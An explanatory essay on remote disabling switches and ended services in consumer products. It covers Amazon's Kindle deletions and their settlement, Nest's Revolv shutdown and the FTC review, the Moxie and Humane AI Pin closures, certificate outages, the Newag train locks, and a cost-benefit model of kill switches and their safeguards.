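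Amazon's best defence was probably that it could not give customers rights it didn't have. MTLR's *Gawronski v. Amazon*, a post on a law review's blog, pointed out that Amazon's sales of the novels infringed copyright. The first-sale doctrine, which lets the buyer of a lawful copy keep or resell it without the copyright owner's permission, would therefore not have protected the readers. This weakens the claims of trespass and conversion, because it is doubtful that the customers "rightfully possessed" the books. The defence is much weaker against the contract claim, because a seller who promises something it cannot deliver normally still owes compensation, usually what it costs the buyer to get what she was promised, here a $9.99 book.

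The computer-fraud claim depended on whether the customers had authorised Amazon to send the command, perhaps by agreeing to use its wireless service. Who owned the books did not matter to this claim, because the customers owned the Kindles. A ruling on that question of authorisation could have affected any company that sends disabling commands to devices it has sold. MTLR warned that the declaration the customers wanted might also make it risky for any online provider to remove content later.

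The customers might never have got a ruling, even without a settlement. One version of Amazon's Kindle licence agreement required disputes to go to confidential arbitration in Seattle and barred class arbitration as far as the law allowed. But it let Amazon go to court if a customer violated the company's intellectual property rights.

### The settlement, clause by clause

In a settlement filed on 25 September, Amazon promised not to "remotely delete or modify" works on Kindles "purchased and being used in the United States", except in four cases. TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* printed the exceptions in full. An American who moves to France with her Kindle appears to lose the settlement's protection.

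Under exception (a), Amazon may delete a work if the user consents, but the clause does not specify how the user must give consent. If accepting a long set of new terms counted, the exception could become very broad.

Exception (b) applies if the user requests a refund or fails to pay, for example because her card company declines the charge. Because the user has to request the refund, Amazon could not use this exception to repeat what it did in July, when it started the refunds itself.

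Exception (c) covers deletions that a judicial or regulatory order requires.

Exception (d) allows a deletion that is "reasonably necessary to protect the consumer" or the operation of the device or its network. Its example is harmful code hidden in a book, which suggests the parties mainly had malware in mind, but the wording is broader. If readers of an unlicensed book could themselves face copyright claims, as argued in MTLR, Amazon might say that deleting the book protects them. That reading seems strained, but the clause doesn't expressly exclude it.

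The promise also does not cover applications, "software or other code", transient content such as blogs, or content that the publisher means to replace with newer versions, according to eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?* (2009). It would therefore not have covered an AI model delivered as an app.

Read plainly, the settlement would have prohibited the July deletions. The customers had not consented to them or asked for refunds, no court had ordered them, and the novels contained no malware.

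Reports disagree about who would receive the $150,000. InformationWeek wrote that Amazon would pay it to the student. *Amazon settles Orwellian suit*, in Maclean's, said that an unspecified part would go to him. TechFlash, which found the settlement document, reported that the money was a fee for the plaintiffs' lawyers and that the lead firm, KamberEdelson, would give its portion to charity. Two firms had signed the complaint, which may explain why the document mentions a portion. AFP noted that the paperwork did not specify how much, if any, the two customers would receive.

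The lawyers had hoped to bring a class action for every affected customer, but Amazon's September offer made it unlikely to succeed. On 7 October, Judge John Coughenour dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means that Gawronski and Bruguier cannot bring the same claims again. In his *Order of Dismissal* (2009), he noted that he had never certified a class and that the settlement did not purport to bind anyone except the named parties. Other customers kept whatever claims they had, but it is less clear that they could enforce Amazon's promise to Gawronski and Bruguier.

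The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had published a list of what a good settlement should require of Amazon: disable its ability to delete books permanently, treat books as sold rather than licensed, let owners choose which updates to install, and let them save annotated books on their own computers. Amazon kept the ability to delete books but promised to restrict its use. This was much less than EFF wanted, though more than the July refunds had given customers.

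### Could a court order bring about the same deletion?

Engadget's *Amazon clarifies Kindle book-deletion policy, can still delete books* objected that exception (c) still allowed "exactly the same situation". A publisher whose rights had been infringed could ask a judge for an order, and Amazon would then delete the books as before but take less of the blame. Engadget also pointed out that no judge can send a bookseller into someone's home to take back a paper book.

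But obtaining an order is much harder than sending a complaint. In July, Amazon acted after the rights holder notified it, and some readers found out only when their books were gone. A rights holder who wants an order has to pay for a lawsuit and persuade a judge that deletion is the right remedy. The judge can ask why money would not be enough. Fewer than 2,000 copies of a $9.99 novel amount to less than $20,000 in lost sales, so it is hard to see why a court would need to take the books away from people who had bought them in good faith.

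Leaving out exception (c) would also have achieved little, because a contract with its customers does not excuse Amazon from obeying a court order. Without the exception, Amazon would presumably have broken its promise rather than defy a judge.

Still, the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Readers would not normally be parties to a dispute between a publisher and Amazon, and Amazon might have little reason to spend money defending their copies. Exception (c) also covers regulators, who may be able to act without a trial. Engadget's comparison with paper books is partly about technical capability, since a court can order Amazon to delete a book remotely only because Amazon is able to. The complaint quotes Farhad Manjoo, a Slate journalist, who argued that Amazon should remove its ability to delete books so that no government could compel the company to use it.

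Only Manjoo's proposal would fully rule out remote deletion, but it would also prevent Amazon from removing malicious code remotely, so the company would have to rely on owners to do it. For novels, that seems acceptable, because e-books are rarely dangerous and it is not unusual for a government to want to suppress a book. It may not be acceptable for software that can do serious damage.

### Buying and licensing since 2009

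California now requires sellers of digital goods to be clearer about what a customer is paying for. AB 2426 took effect on 1 January 2025 and covers books, code, applications and games, among other things, according to Morrison Foerster's *A New California Digital Content Law Establishes New Requirements for Advertisers*. Morgan Lewis' *California Becomes First State to Pass Law Targeting Advertising of Digital Media* (2024) explains that a seller that can revoke access after the customer has paid may use words like "buy" or "purchase" only if it gets the customer to acknowledge the licence terms or gives a clear and conspicuous statement about the licence before the transaction. A violation can be a misdemeanour and can lead to civil penalties.

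Collins (2026) reported in *Selling Digital Goods in California* that consumers' lawyers had begun filing proposed class actions under the law, including one against the video-game retailer GameStop.

The law regulates what sellers tell customers, so a seller that makes the right disclosure can still delete what it has sold. The law would have helped with one of Gawronski's complaints, that Amazon had never told him it could delete books. But it might also have weakened his case, because customers who have ticked a box acknowledging that their licence is revocable will find it harder to claim that they expected to keep the book forever. The law applies only where the seller can revoke access, so a company that gives up that ability can keep using the word "buy" without the extra notice.

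Amazon seems to have changed its wording around the same time. Tsai (2025) quoted an online commenter who noticed a new disclaimer near the button for buying Kindle books. The California law may be the reason, since it took effect only weeks earlier.

Amazon also made it harder for customers to keep copies out of its reach. On 26 February 2025 it ended "Download & transfer via USB", which had let customers save purchased books to a computer and copy them to a Kindle by cable. Amazon may have wanted to curb piracy, because people could strip the copy protection from the files fairly easily, according to Android Authority's *Amazon is taking away a Kindle tool that pirates loved* (2025). But some honest customers had used the option to keep backups in case Amazon deleted or edited their books, as Friedman noted in *Amazon Kindle Removes Download Option via USB*. Customers with backups did not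 have to rely on Amazon's promise. They can still copy their own documents to a Kindle, and backups made before the deadline remain on their computers.

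## What happened when the Revolv hub was shut down?

Revolv hubs stopped working in 2016 because Nest Labs ended the online service they needed. Nest first offered owners compensation case by case, then gave full refunds. FTC staff were concerned that this was unfair to consumers, but they closed their investigation without deciding whether the shutdown was lawful.

Revolv, a start-up, began selling the hub for $299 around September 2013. Smart-home devices use several radio standards, so a phone cannot communicate directly with every lamp or lock. Hackaday (2016) counted seven radio modules in the hub, including Wi-Fi, Z-Wave, Zigbee and Insteon, which let one app control products from many companies. The hub could also run devices automatically, for example at a set time or when the owner's phone came near the house.

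Some of the hub's radios did not work when it went on sale. Revolv promised to turn on the Zigbee radio with a firmware update, and released that update on the day it announced its sale to Nest, according to Sound & Vision's *Exciting News! We Pulled the Plug On Your Smart Home Hub*. The $299 hub came with a "Lifetime Subscription", which promised updates and continuing access to Revolv's servers. The app needed those servers even when the phone, the hub and the lamp being controlled were in the same room.

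### A lifetime of about 20 months

Nest, part of the same group as Google, bought Revolv in October 2014 and immediately stopped selling the hub. It kept the service running until 2016. In late February that year, it announced in the app and on Revolv's website that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May.

Nest described this as 75 days' notice, but SlashGear's *Nest Bought And Abandoned Revolv* (2016) reported that the site had a registered hub and never received a notification. In-app messages are a poor way to reach hub owners, who have little reason to open the app when their lights turn on automatically every evening.

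In its letter closing the investigation, the FTC (2016) dated the shutdown to 19 June, five weeks after the date Nest had announced. The FTC did not explain the difference, but Nest may have used the extra time to contact owners about refunds.

Someone who bought a hub in October 2014 could use it for about 20 months, which comes to $15 a month. Hackaday wrote that Nest interpreted "lifetime" as the lifetime of the product. That reading is circular, because the hub worked only as long as Nest chose to run the server. Under that reading, Nest could have ended the service after a week without breaking its promise. Most buyers probably expected the service to last as long as the hardware.

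By April, Revolv's website no longer mentioned the subscription and told owners that their one-year warranty had expired, according to Business Insider's *The smart-home device that Google is deliberately disabling* (2016). The warranty had little to do with the shutdown, since it covered defects in materials and workmanship and the hubs weren't defective.

A Nest spokesperson told VentureBeat (2016) that the company could no longer allocate resources to Revolv because it was concentrating on Works with Nest, a programme that lets other companies' devices communicate with Nest's. Nest withdrew the server and did not need to change anything on the hubs. Unlike Samsung with the Note 7, Nest had no safety reason to hurry and did not claim that the hubs were dangerous. A hub kept running with a substitute server would not have put the neighbours at risk of a fire.

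EFF argued that owners should be free to connect their $299 hubs to a server run by a competitor, a friend or themselves. If the hub had a digital lock controlling access to its copyrighted software, an owner who broke it to do this might have violated American copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking such locks, though courts disagreed about how far it reached. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions, had recently allowed players to keep some abandoned video games working for local play, but had not considered home hubs.

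Nest could have made this easier by publishing the server software and giving owners permission to modify the hub. It might have had reasons not to. Revolv's founders wrote that their technology had become an integral part of Works with Nest, and a hub that controls door locks but gets no security updates may become easier to attack. But Nest could have warned owners about the security risk and let them decide.

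### From individual offers to full refunds

The shutdown got little attention until 4 April, when Arlo Gilbert, the chief executive of a medical app company, attacked it in a blog post on Medium. He had used his hub to control his lights and a music system. Pressman (2016) reported in *Nest's Meager Response To Revolv Users Falls Short* that the post got widespread coverage and led others to question whether Nest and Google would keep their commitments to buyers of their other products.

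On 5 April, Nest told VentureBeat that it had been working with "the small number of Revolv customers" case by case since February, and that compensation was possible. It would not say how much it might pay or how many hubs were about to stop working. Owners had to email the company to ask for money.

Nest was offering full refunds within a couple of weeks, according to Perzanowski (2016), *FTC's Revolv investigation*. Perzanowski, a law professor, guessed that the FTC's investigation had a lot to do with the change. He happened to meet FTC lawyers on the morning the story broke, and they already knew about the shutdown. His guess is plausible, but the bad publicity came at about the same time. Nest wanted to keep selling smart-home products, so it might have offered refunds to end the publicity even without the investigation.

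Refunds were also fairly cheap if Nest had as few customers as it suggested. Full refunds for 5,000 hubs (an invented figure) would be a one-time cost of about $1.5 million, while running the service costs money every year. Some of that yearly cost, such as paying engineers to fix security holes, hardly depends on the number of users. A company with few customers therefore has more reason to end a service and can more easily afford to compensate them.

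A refund probably came closer to covering a Revolv owner's loss than the loss of Kindle readers who had annotated their books. The Revolv owner had to choose another hub and set up her devices again, and might have found that the new hub didn't support all of them, but she had not lost months of work.

### What the FTC staff decided

The FTC staff investigated Nest under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the test that staff later set out in FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

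1. It is likely to cause consumers substantial injury.
2. Consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

In the closing letter, dated 7 July 2016, the staff expressed concern that reasonable consumers would not expect the company's actions to make the hubs unusable. They also thought that disabling the hubs would cause "unjustified, substantial consumer injury" that owners could not reasonably avoid, which largely matches the first two conditions. The word "unjustified" may refer to the third, but the staff did not list any benefits or weigh them against the injury.

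Nest's best argument would probably have been that requiring companies to run an acquired product's servers indefinitely may discourage them from buying small competitors, and may lead start-ups to charge more or offer fewer online features. That supports letting companies end services, but it doesn't explain why customers should bear the cost, especially when the seller promised them a lifetime subscription and the acquirer could afford refunds.

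Nest might also have argued that customers could have avoided the injury by choosing a hub that did not need a server. But they would have had to know before buying that the app depended on a server and that the company might turn it off. The promise of a lifetime subscription would have reassured customers who asked about this.

The staff did not mention the Lifetime Subscription in the letter, but they cited a case about a similar promise in a footnote. Orkin, a pest-control company, had sold "lifetime" guarantees for a fixed annual fee and later raised the fee. The FTC held in 1986 that this was unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Orkin's customers could keep their protection by paying more, an option Revolv's customers did not have. But Orkin had broken contracts that set a definite fee, and it is less clear what Revolv had promised.

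The staff gave three main reasons for closing the investigation. Revolv had sold a limited number of units, Nest was providing full refunds, and Nest had announced the refunds on the website, in the app and by email to purchasers. The email matters because it could reach people who had stopped opening the app. The staff also relied on confidential information from Nest, so outsiders cannot fully check their reasoning.

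None of these reasons implies that the shutdown was lawful. Refunds reduce the injury after the event, and a small number of units makes a case less worth pursuing. The staff wrote that the decision "should not be construed as a determination that a violation did not occur", and that the Commission could still act later. Another company could reasonably infer that full refunds would help it avoid enforcement action, but not that it may disable its products if it refunds buyers, or that it must always do so.

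Perzanowski called refunds the best outcome for most owners short of making Nest continue the service. He also asked which injuries the FTC would take seriously if a company left a device partly working. The letter does little to answer that question. If Nest had removed only half the hub's functions, it would have been much harder to work out how much of the $299 each owner had lost.

### How many makers disclose a support period?

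After the investigation, the FTC urged makers of connected products to consider whether buyers were getting a fixed-term rental or something they would own and could rely on for the life of the device. Eight years later, FTC staff found that most of the makers they checked did not tell buyers how long support would last.

For the 2024 survey, staff chose 184 products in 64 categories, from light bulbs and home hubs to hearing aids and blood glucose monitors. They spent up to three minutes on each product's page on the manufacturer's website and up to three more on a Google search. On 163 of the pages, or 88.6 per cent, they found neither the length of software support nor an end date. They found no support information through Google for 124 products, and none by either method for 120, or about 65 per cent.

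For 30 of the products whose pages lacked the information, the Google search led staff to it elsewhere on the manufacturer's site, where a shopper would be unlikely to look.

The survey doesn't measure what share of all connected products lack a disclosed support period. Staff drew the products largely from lists of recommended and tested devices, and they did not open manuals, warranties or terms of use. A longer search might have found more disclosures, but three minutes per product is probably more than most people would spend looking for the support period of a small appliance such as a toaster.

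Even the 21 product pages that counted as disclosing something were not always useful. Some used phrases such as "lifetime technical support", but the maker of one such product gave a 2028 end date on its support page, and security updates for another had already stopped in 2021. Revolv's Lifetime Subscription would presumably have counted as a disclosure too, although buyers could not have reliably learned from it when the hub would stop working.

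FTC staff wrote that failing to disclose how long a product will be supported might, depending on the facts, violate the FTC Act or the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act. The Warranty Act requires sellers to make written warranties available before the sale if a product costs more than $15. This was a staff opinion, not a new rule. Consumer Reports, US PIRG and other groups had asked the FTC in September 2024 for guidance on "software tethering", in which a product depends on its maker's software or servers after the sale.

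A clear end date for support would have helped Revolv's customers decide what the hub was worth to them. But a company can keep a promise of support only while it has the money to run the servers.

### Moxie and the Humane AI Pin

Moxie was a talking robot about a foot tall that helped children practise social skills such as taking turns and making eye contact. It cost about $800, according to Aftermath. Longreads (2026) recounted that its maker, Embodied, announced in 2024 that it was closing, and that the robots depended on servers the company could no longer pay for. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* reported that Embodied had failed to get a crucial round of funding and that most buyers would not get a refund.

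When Moxie launched, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 90 per cent of the processing took place on the robot. Moxie could still have depended on its servers, because a robot can't hold a conversation offline if even one essential step needs the cloud.

Embodied's chief executive told Popular Science, in *‘I love you… goodbye’*, that some parents had offered to pay much higher subscription fees and others had suggested publishing the technology. The company then released OpenMoxie, a program that runs on a home computer and takes over some of the work of Embodied's servers. Embodied told owners in its *OpenMoxie Release* that they also had to install an update, version 24.10.803, and that its servers would stop by 30 January 2025. Owners who had not installed the update before the shutdown could not use OpenMoxie, according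 to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die*.

Note 7 owners who wanted to keep their phones had a reason to avoid updates, but a Moxie owner who avoided them would have lost her robot. Embodied could deliver the update only while its servers were running, so a robot that missed it could not get it later.

To follow the instructions in DeSciL's copy of the *OpenMoxie* project, parents have to install Docker, a tool for running packaged software, and type commands into a terminal. They also need a paid account with OpenAI, whose servers turn the child's speech into text and generate the robot's replies. Activities such as reading and Daily Missions still work, but some newer ones are missing. With OpenMoxie, the robot no longer needs Embodied's servers but depends on OpenAI's, although a programmer could change the published code to use another service or a locally run model.

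Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, criticised the project's technical difficulty, late notice and lack of support, and called it damage control. That seems a little harsh on a company with no money left, but they are right that many families could not have used the project. They also showed 72 American adults a video of distressed children losing their Moxies and asked what should have happened. The most common suggestion for a more durable design was to let the robot work offline. The video probably influenced the answers, but slightly more participants still opposed continuing the service than supported it.

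Inc. Russia reports that a new owner brought Moxie back in 2025 but later announced that it too was closing and directed users to OpenMoxie. If that is correct, families had to find a replacement for the service a second time.

The Humane AI Pin was a $700 device worn on clothing, with a camera, a microphone and a small laser projector. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy parts of Humane for $116 million, but not the Pin (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). According to Android Authority (2025), owners had about ten days before calls, messages and AI answers stopped at noon Pacific time on 28 February. Humane planned to delete all customer data at the same time, so owners had to download their photos and notes before then.

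Humane told owners they could still use offline features "like battery level" (quoted in Willison, 2025). TechSpot (2025) reported that the company offered refunds only for Pins shipped on or after 15 November 2024, and that owners had to claim them by 27 February. Everyone else lost the full $700, although the Pin had worked for less than a year (MacRumors, *Humane's $700 Ai Pin Discontinued and Defunct After Less Than 1 Year*, 2025).

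Nest gave its customers more notice than Humane did and better refunds than either Humane or Embodied. Unlike Embodied, it also had a wealthy parent company. The FTC staff treated refunds as an important reason to close the Revolv case, but a refund requirement does little when the company has run out of money. Customers of a company like Embodied need a product that can work without the company, or money set aside before the company fails.

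### What local operation would have saved

How much each product could have done without its maker's servers depends on the function:

| Product | Could have worked locally | Would still have needed an outside service |
|---|---|---|
| Revolv hub | Controlling lights, locks and thermostats from inside the home; timed routines | Control from far away; new security updates |
| Moxie | Many activities; conversation, if the robot or a home computer could run suitable AI models | New activities and updates |
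| Humane AI Pin | Taking and storing photos and notes; perhaps simple AI tasks on a nearby computer | Calls, messages and current information |

Revolv would have gained the most. The hub already had the radios to control devices in the home, so a local connection to the app could have preserved most of what people had bought it for. Moxie would have needed AI models that could understand a child and reply quickly on modest hardware, and the conversations might have been worse. The Pin would have lost many of its functions in any case, but its owners could have kept their photos.

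Local operation also has a safety drawback. If Moxie had begun giving children dangerous advice, Embodied could have switched off the servers and stopped the conversations in every connected home. It can't do that to a robot that runs entirely on a family's own equipment. Once an open-weight AI model is published, its developer likewise can't switch off the copies people run themselves.

The maker of a product like Moxie could keep its servers running while it supports the product and release a local replacement for them before support ends. It would have to write and test the replacement early, while it still had staff to help customers and could still send the last update.

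## When does the switch itself cause harm?

A switch that can stop every unit of a product can do so even when nothing is wrong with them. This can happen if the company makes a mistake, an attacker takes control of the switch, or the company uses it against its own customers.

Without a switch, devices mostly fail separately. Suppose that 100,000 heaters each have an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking down in a given year (the numbers are invented). About 1,000 will break each year, usually between 900 and 1,100, or roughly 20 a week. Now suppose they share a switch that has a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly stopping all of them. The switch also causes an average of 1,000 failures a year, but it does so by stopping all 100,000 heaters on the same day, on average once a century. Repairers can cope with 20 broken heaters a week but not with 100,000 at once, and neighbours would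 have no working heaters to lend.

### Wrong answers and forgotten dates

In August 2007, Windows Genuine Advantage, Microsoft's system for checking licences, wrongly identified thousands of customers' copies of Windows as not genuine. According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, someone had accidentally sent unfinished code to the servers customers used. Those servers lacked another change the code needed, so they refused valid requests.

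Microsoft removed the code and fixed activation, the check on new installations, in under thirty minutes. But validation, the check on copies already in use, kept failing for about 20 hours, according to eWeek's *Vista Validation Woes Caused by Preproduction Code*. Computerworld's *Microsoft blames WGA meltdown on human error* reported that Microsoft later admitted it had lacked the monitoring needed to tell whether the fix had worked.

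The outage did little damage. Microsoft counted fewer than 12,000 affected systems. *Windows Genuine Advantage Outage* (Cherry, 2007) reports that those running Windows Vista lost features such as the Aero graphical interface but kept working. Owners could restore these features by repeating the check on Microsoft's website and restarting.

Microsoft said this was not an outage, because its system treats every copy as genuine when the servers are down, BetaNews' *Microsoft* (2007) reported. That is true, but it didn't help these customers, because the servers were responding and wrongly identified their copies as not genuine. The customers would have been better off if the servers had crashed, since their copies would then have been treated as genuine.

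A mistake in May 2019 by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, affected far more people. Mozilla signs add-ons, the small programs that extend Firefox, and the signatures depend on certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular party and is valid until a certain date. Nearly all add-ons relied on the same intermediate certificate, which linked each add-on's own certificate to Mozilla's master key. When it expired, those add-ons stopped working for millions of users, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019).

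Mozilla knew when the intermediate certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement, but it did not realise that every add-on's permission to run would expire with it. In an earlier incident, its engineers had turned off the expiry check for a different kind of certificate, which left people confused about whether Firefox still checked the intermediate one. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that the company's test plan never covered how the browser would behave on future dates.

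Mozilla noticed the problem at about 6 p.m. Pacific time and delivered a first fix at 2:44 the next morning, according to BTW Media. Firefox checked certificates only about once a day, so some users presumably got the fix before their add-ons stopped working. A permanent fix followed within a week.

Google made a similar mistake with a much older certificate. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audios, which play video and music from a phone on a television or speaker, began showing an "untrusted device" error. Dataconomy's *Your Chromecast might work again* (2025) reported that a ten-year certificate issued by Google had expired. PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?* (2025) reported that all devices of both models had stopped working properly.

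Google's update moved them to a certificate that lasts until 2045, when few of them are likely to be in use. That suits ageing devices, but renewing a certificate only every ten or twenty years is risky. The company may have to rely on people who have never done it before, and it won't discover a broken procedure as soon as it would if it renewed every month.

### The destroyed routers

Between 25 and 27 October 2023, unidentified attackers disabled more than 600,000 home and small-office routers belonging to customers of one American internet provider. The provider had issued the routers, which were of three models, according to The Hacker News (2024), citing a report by security researchers at Lumen Technologies. Lumen wrote that the routers were permanently inoperable and that the provider had to replace them. It had "high confidence" that a malicious firmware update was intended to cause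 an outage, as quoted in TheBlaze's *Cyberattack took out more than 600,000 routers*.

An attacker could install such firmware by taking over the provider's update system, or by breaking into the routers one at a time with an automated tool. The attack is an example of a captured switch only in the first case, but either way it shows how much damage someone can do by replacing the firmware on many similar devices. Signing the firmware doesn't prevent this if the attacker has the signing key or controls the computers that use the key.

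An attacker who wants to cause harm also has no reason to make the damage reversible. Microsoft, Mozilla and Google all wanted to undo their mistakes, and their customers' devices could still receive a fix. The routers could no longer receive one, so somebody had to deliver more than 600,000 replacements to people who had just lost their internet connection.

### The Newag trains

Researchers in Poland say they found a hidden switch in passenger trains made by Newag, which denies it. In 2022 several of its Impuls trains would not start after an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), had serviced them. With more than half of the trains out of service, the Lower Silesian railway had to change its timetable and find replacements, according to RAILTARGET, a rail news site. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, although no such system appeared in 20,000 pages of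 documentation. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand złoty a day and hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find the cause.

Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' control computers and worked out how it behaved. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes several locks that the group reported. One locked a train that had not moved for more than 21 days, which may easily happen during a long service. Another depended on whether the train's GPS position was inside certain areas, which included independent workshops. Train 31WE-015 locked itself on 21 November and 21 December each year and unlocked itself on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.

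If the researchers are right, the locks were already in the trains' software, so keeping a train offline would not have helped. The owner also didn't know about the locks and so had no reason to try.

In their talk *We've not been trained for this*, Kowalczyk, q3k and Stepniewicz (2024) said train operators reported paying Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes. Such fees would give Newag a motive to lock trains, although a company might charge the same to fix a fault it hadn't caused.

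Newag has said that its software is clean and it has never added anything designed to cause failures. When the story broke in December 2023, it blamed interference by third parties, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). Its president suggested that competitors might have altered the software, Railway Technology reported. Yet in its copyright suit against SPS and the researchers, Newag stated that Dragon Sector had not installed any modified software. That statement makes it hard for Newag to claim that Dragon Sector added the locks, though it does not rule out someone else having done so.

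Both sides have an interest in the outcome. A competitor of Newag's paid for Dragon Sector's analysis, and Newag commissioned the audit it now cites as a refutation. However, Woźniak writes that Poland's national computer emergency team found the researchers' conclusions credible, and the researchers got trains running by changing the stored values they had identified as the cause. This is quite strong evidence that the locks existed, but weaker evidence about who wrote them and why, although the locations and dates are hard to explain as accidents.

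Newag's copyright argument could affect anyone who looks for a hidden switch. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (translate it back into a form people can read) to correct errors. Newag argues that this does not protect the researchers, because they only changed a stored setting and did not correct an error. But they could hardly have known which setting to change without reading the program. If Newag's argument succeeds, owners may have a clearer right to investigate an accidental bug than a deliberate lock.

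Safety rules also limited the researchers. Changing the software would have required a new certification before the train could run on public tracks, so they changed only stored settings. The date lock on 31WE-015 did not depend on such a setting, so they left it in place.

No court had settled the dispute by May 2026. Newag was seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation, according to *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (Spider's Web, 2026). In May, the company said that these cases were continuing and that its audit had not found the reported mechanisms (statement in wPolityce, *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*). *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak* (Do Rzeczy) reported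 that a criminal investigation was also still open, and that Newag stressed nobody had formally accused any of its employees.

Newag also tried to sue Paulina Matysiak, an MP who had raised the matter in parliament. A court in Tarnów rejected the suit because of her parliamentary immunity, according to wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!*, and the company then asked parliament to lift that immunity. Whatever the truth about the trains, researchers who think they have found a hidden switch in another company's product now know that reporting it could mean years in court.

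### When is a switch worth having?

A designer has to compare these risks with the hazard that the switch is meant to contain. Leaving aside the cost of building it, a switch is worth having if

expected harm averted > expected cost of false triggers + expected cost of capture

Each expected amount is the chance that an event happens in a year multiplied by the harm it would do. The harm averted should be counted after subtracting the harm that even a correct shutdown can do to people, which Verizon feared when it refused to pass on the Note 7 update.

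Suppose a company has sold a million electric heaters (all the numbers here are invented). Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that it discovers a dangerous fault, which would cause $50 million of fire damage even with an ordinary recall. A switch that reaches 85 per cent of the heaters would prevent $42.5 million of that damage. A false trigger stops every heater for a day, which costs each owner $5. An attacker who takes control of the switch ruins every heater, and each heater costs $200 to replace.

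| Event | Chance per year | Saving or cost if it happens | Expected amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fault, contained by the switch | 2% | $42.5 million saved | $850,000 saved |
| False trigger | 5% | $5 million lost | $250,000 lost |
| Capture | 0.2% | $200 million lost | $400,000 lost |

The switch saves $850,000 a year and costs $650,000, so it is barely worth having. If the chance of capture were 0.3 per cent instead of 0.2, the savings and costs would be equal. The company could hardly learn from experience which rate is correct, because even if it sold ten such products, it would expect only one capture in fifty years at the lower rate.

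If a false trigger cost $9 per heater instead of $5, the switch would again only break even. The $5 figure may be too high for a mild day, but on a freezing night some owners would have to pay for a hotel, and a few who couldn't leave home might die. False triggers are more likely on an ordinary day than on the worst one, but a designer who considers only ordinary days will underestimate the average cost.

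The answer depends most on whether the heaters can recover. If they keep a copy of their old firmware that an attacker cannot erase, a capture leaves owners without heating for two days instead of forcing them to buy a new heater. The loss then falls from $200 million to $10 million, and the expected loss from $400,000 to $20,000 a year. The chance of capture could rise to 6 per cent before the switch stopped being worthwhile, so the company would no longer need a very precise estimate of it.

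The comparison also depends on what the company would do without the switch. If the heaters would receive security updates anyway, an attacker could ruin them through the update system, so leaving out the switch would not avoid the $400,000. The fair comparison is then between $850,000 and the $250,000 for false triggers. A company that would otherwise sell heaters with no network connection has to count the whole risk of capture.

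The calculation assumes that the designer counts everyone's costs equally, which a company may not do. If a company charges €20,000 each time a customer needs a lock removed, the fee is income for the company and a loss for the customer. The customer can't do the calculation if nobody has told her the lock exists.

### Safeguards and their costs

In a staged rollout, the company sends the disabling command to a few devices first and waits to see what happens before sending it to the rest. If the heater company starts with 1 per cent of its heaters and notices any mistake within a day, a false trigger costs $50,000 instead of $5 million. When the fault is real, a day's delay costs about $425,000 if the $42.5 million of preventable damage would occur evenly over 100 days. At a 2 per cent annual chance of a fault, that averages $8,500 a year, far less than the roughly $247,000 a year saved on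 false triggers. But staging would be a bad idea for a fault that does most of its damage in the first few hours.

An attacker who controls the company's systems can skip the stages. To prevent this, each heater could wait a random number of days before acting on a command, but then the company could not act quickly in an emergency. Staging also doesn't help if a certificate expires on every heater at once. The company could give different batches different expiry dates, so that the first failures would alert it before the other batches expired.

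Requiring signatures from several key holders makes the switch harder to capture. Suppose each key has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, and each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable when the company needs a signature. If any two of three holders must sign, the chance that a thief gets enough keys falls to about 0.12 per cent, and the chance that the company can't get enough signatures falls to about 0.7 per cent. If all three must sign, theft becomes almost impossible, but the company will fail to get the signatures about 14 per cent of the time.

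These figures hold only if the keys fail independently. Three keys in the same building, or three managers who approve whatever the engineers send them, offer much less protection. If all the holders work for the company, they do little to stop it from using the switch for its own benefit. A holder outside the company could refuse, as Verizon did for six days, but might also refuse when the hazard is real.

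A grace period lets a device keep working for a time after its permission lapses or a server refuses it. Mozilla released its first fix in under nine hours, so a one-day grace period that alerted Mozilla when it began might have spared most Firefox users. Microsoft in effect allowed unlimited grace when its servers didn't respond, but none when they returned a wrong answer. If Windows had waited for a second refusal 24 hours after the first, none of the affected customers would have lost anything, because the fault lasted only about 20 hours. The drawback is that a dangerous device also keeps running during the grace period, as does one whose owner is trying to evade the switch.

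A reduced mode limits the harm of a mistake, since people can put up with a plainer Windows desktop more easily than a computer that won't start. But it also gives less protection against the hazard. If the heater company's switch only halved the heating power, it might prevent 60 per cent as much fire damage as a full shutoff, worth $510,000 a year, while a false trigger might cost owners $1 each, or $50,000 a year in total. The expected cost of capture would stay at $400,000, because an attacker who can replace the firmware can ignore the reduced mode. The switch would then be worth $60,000 a year instead of $200,000. The reduced mode would compare better with a full shutoff if the heaters could recover from an attack or if each false trigger cost more.

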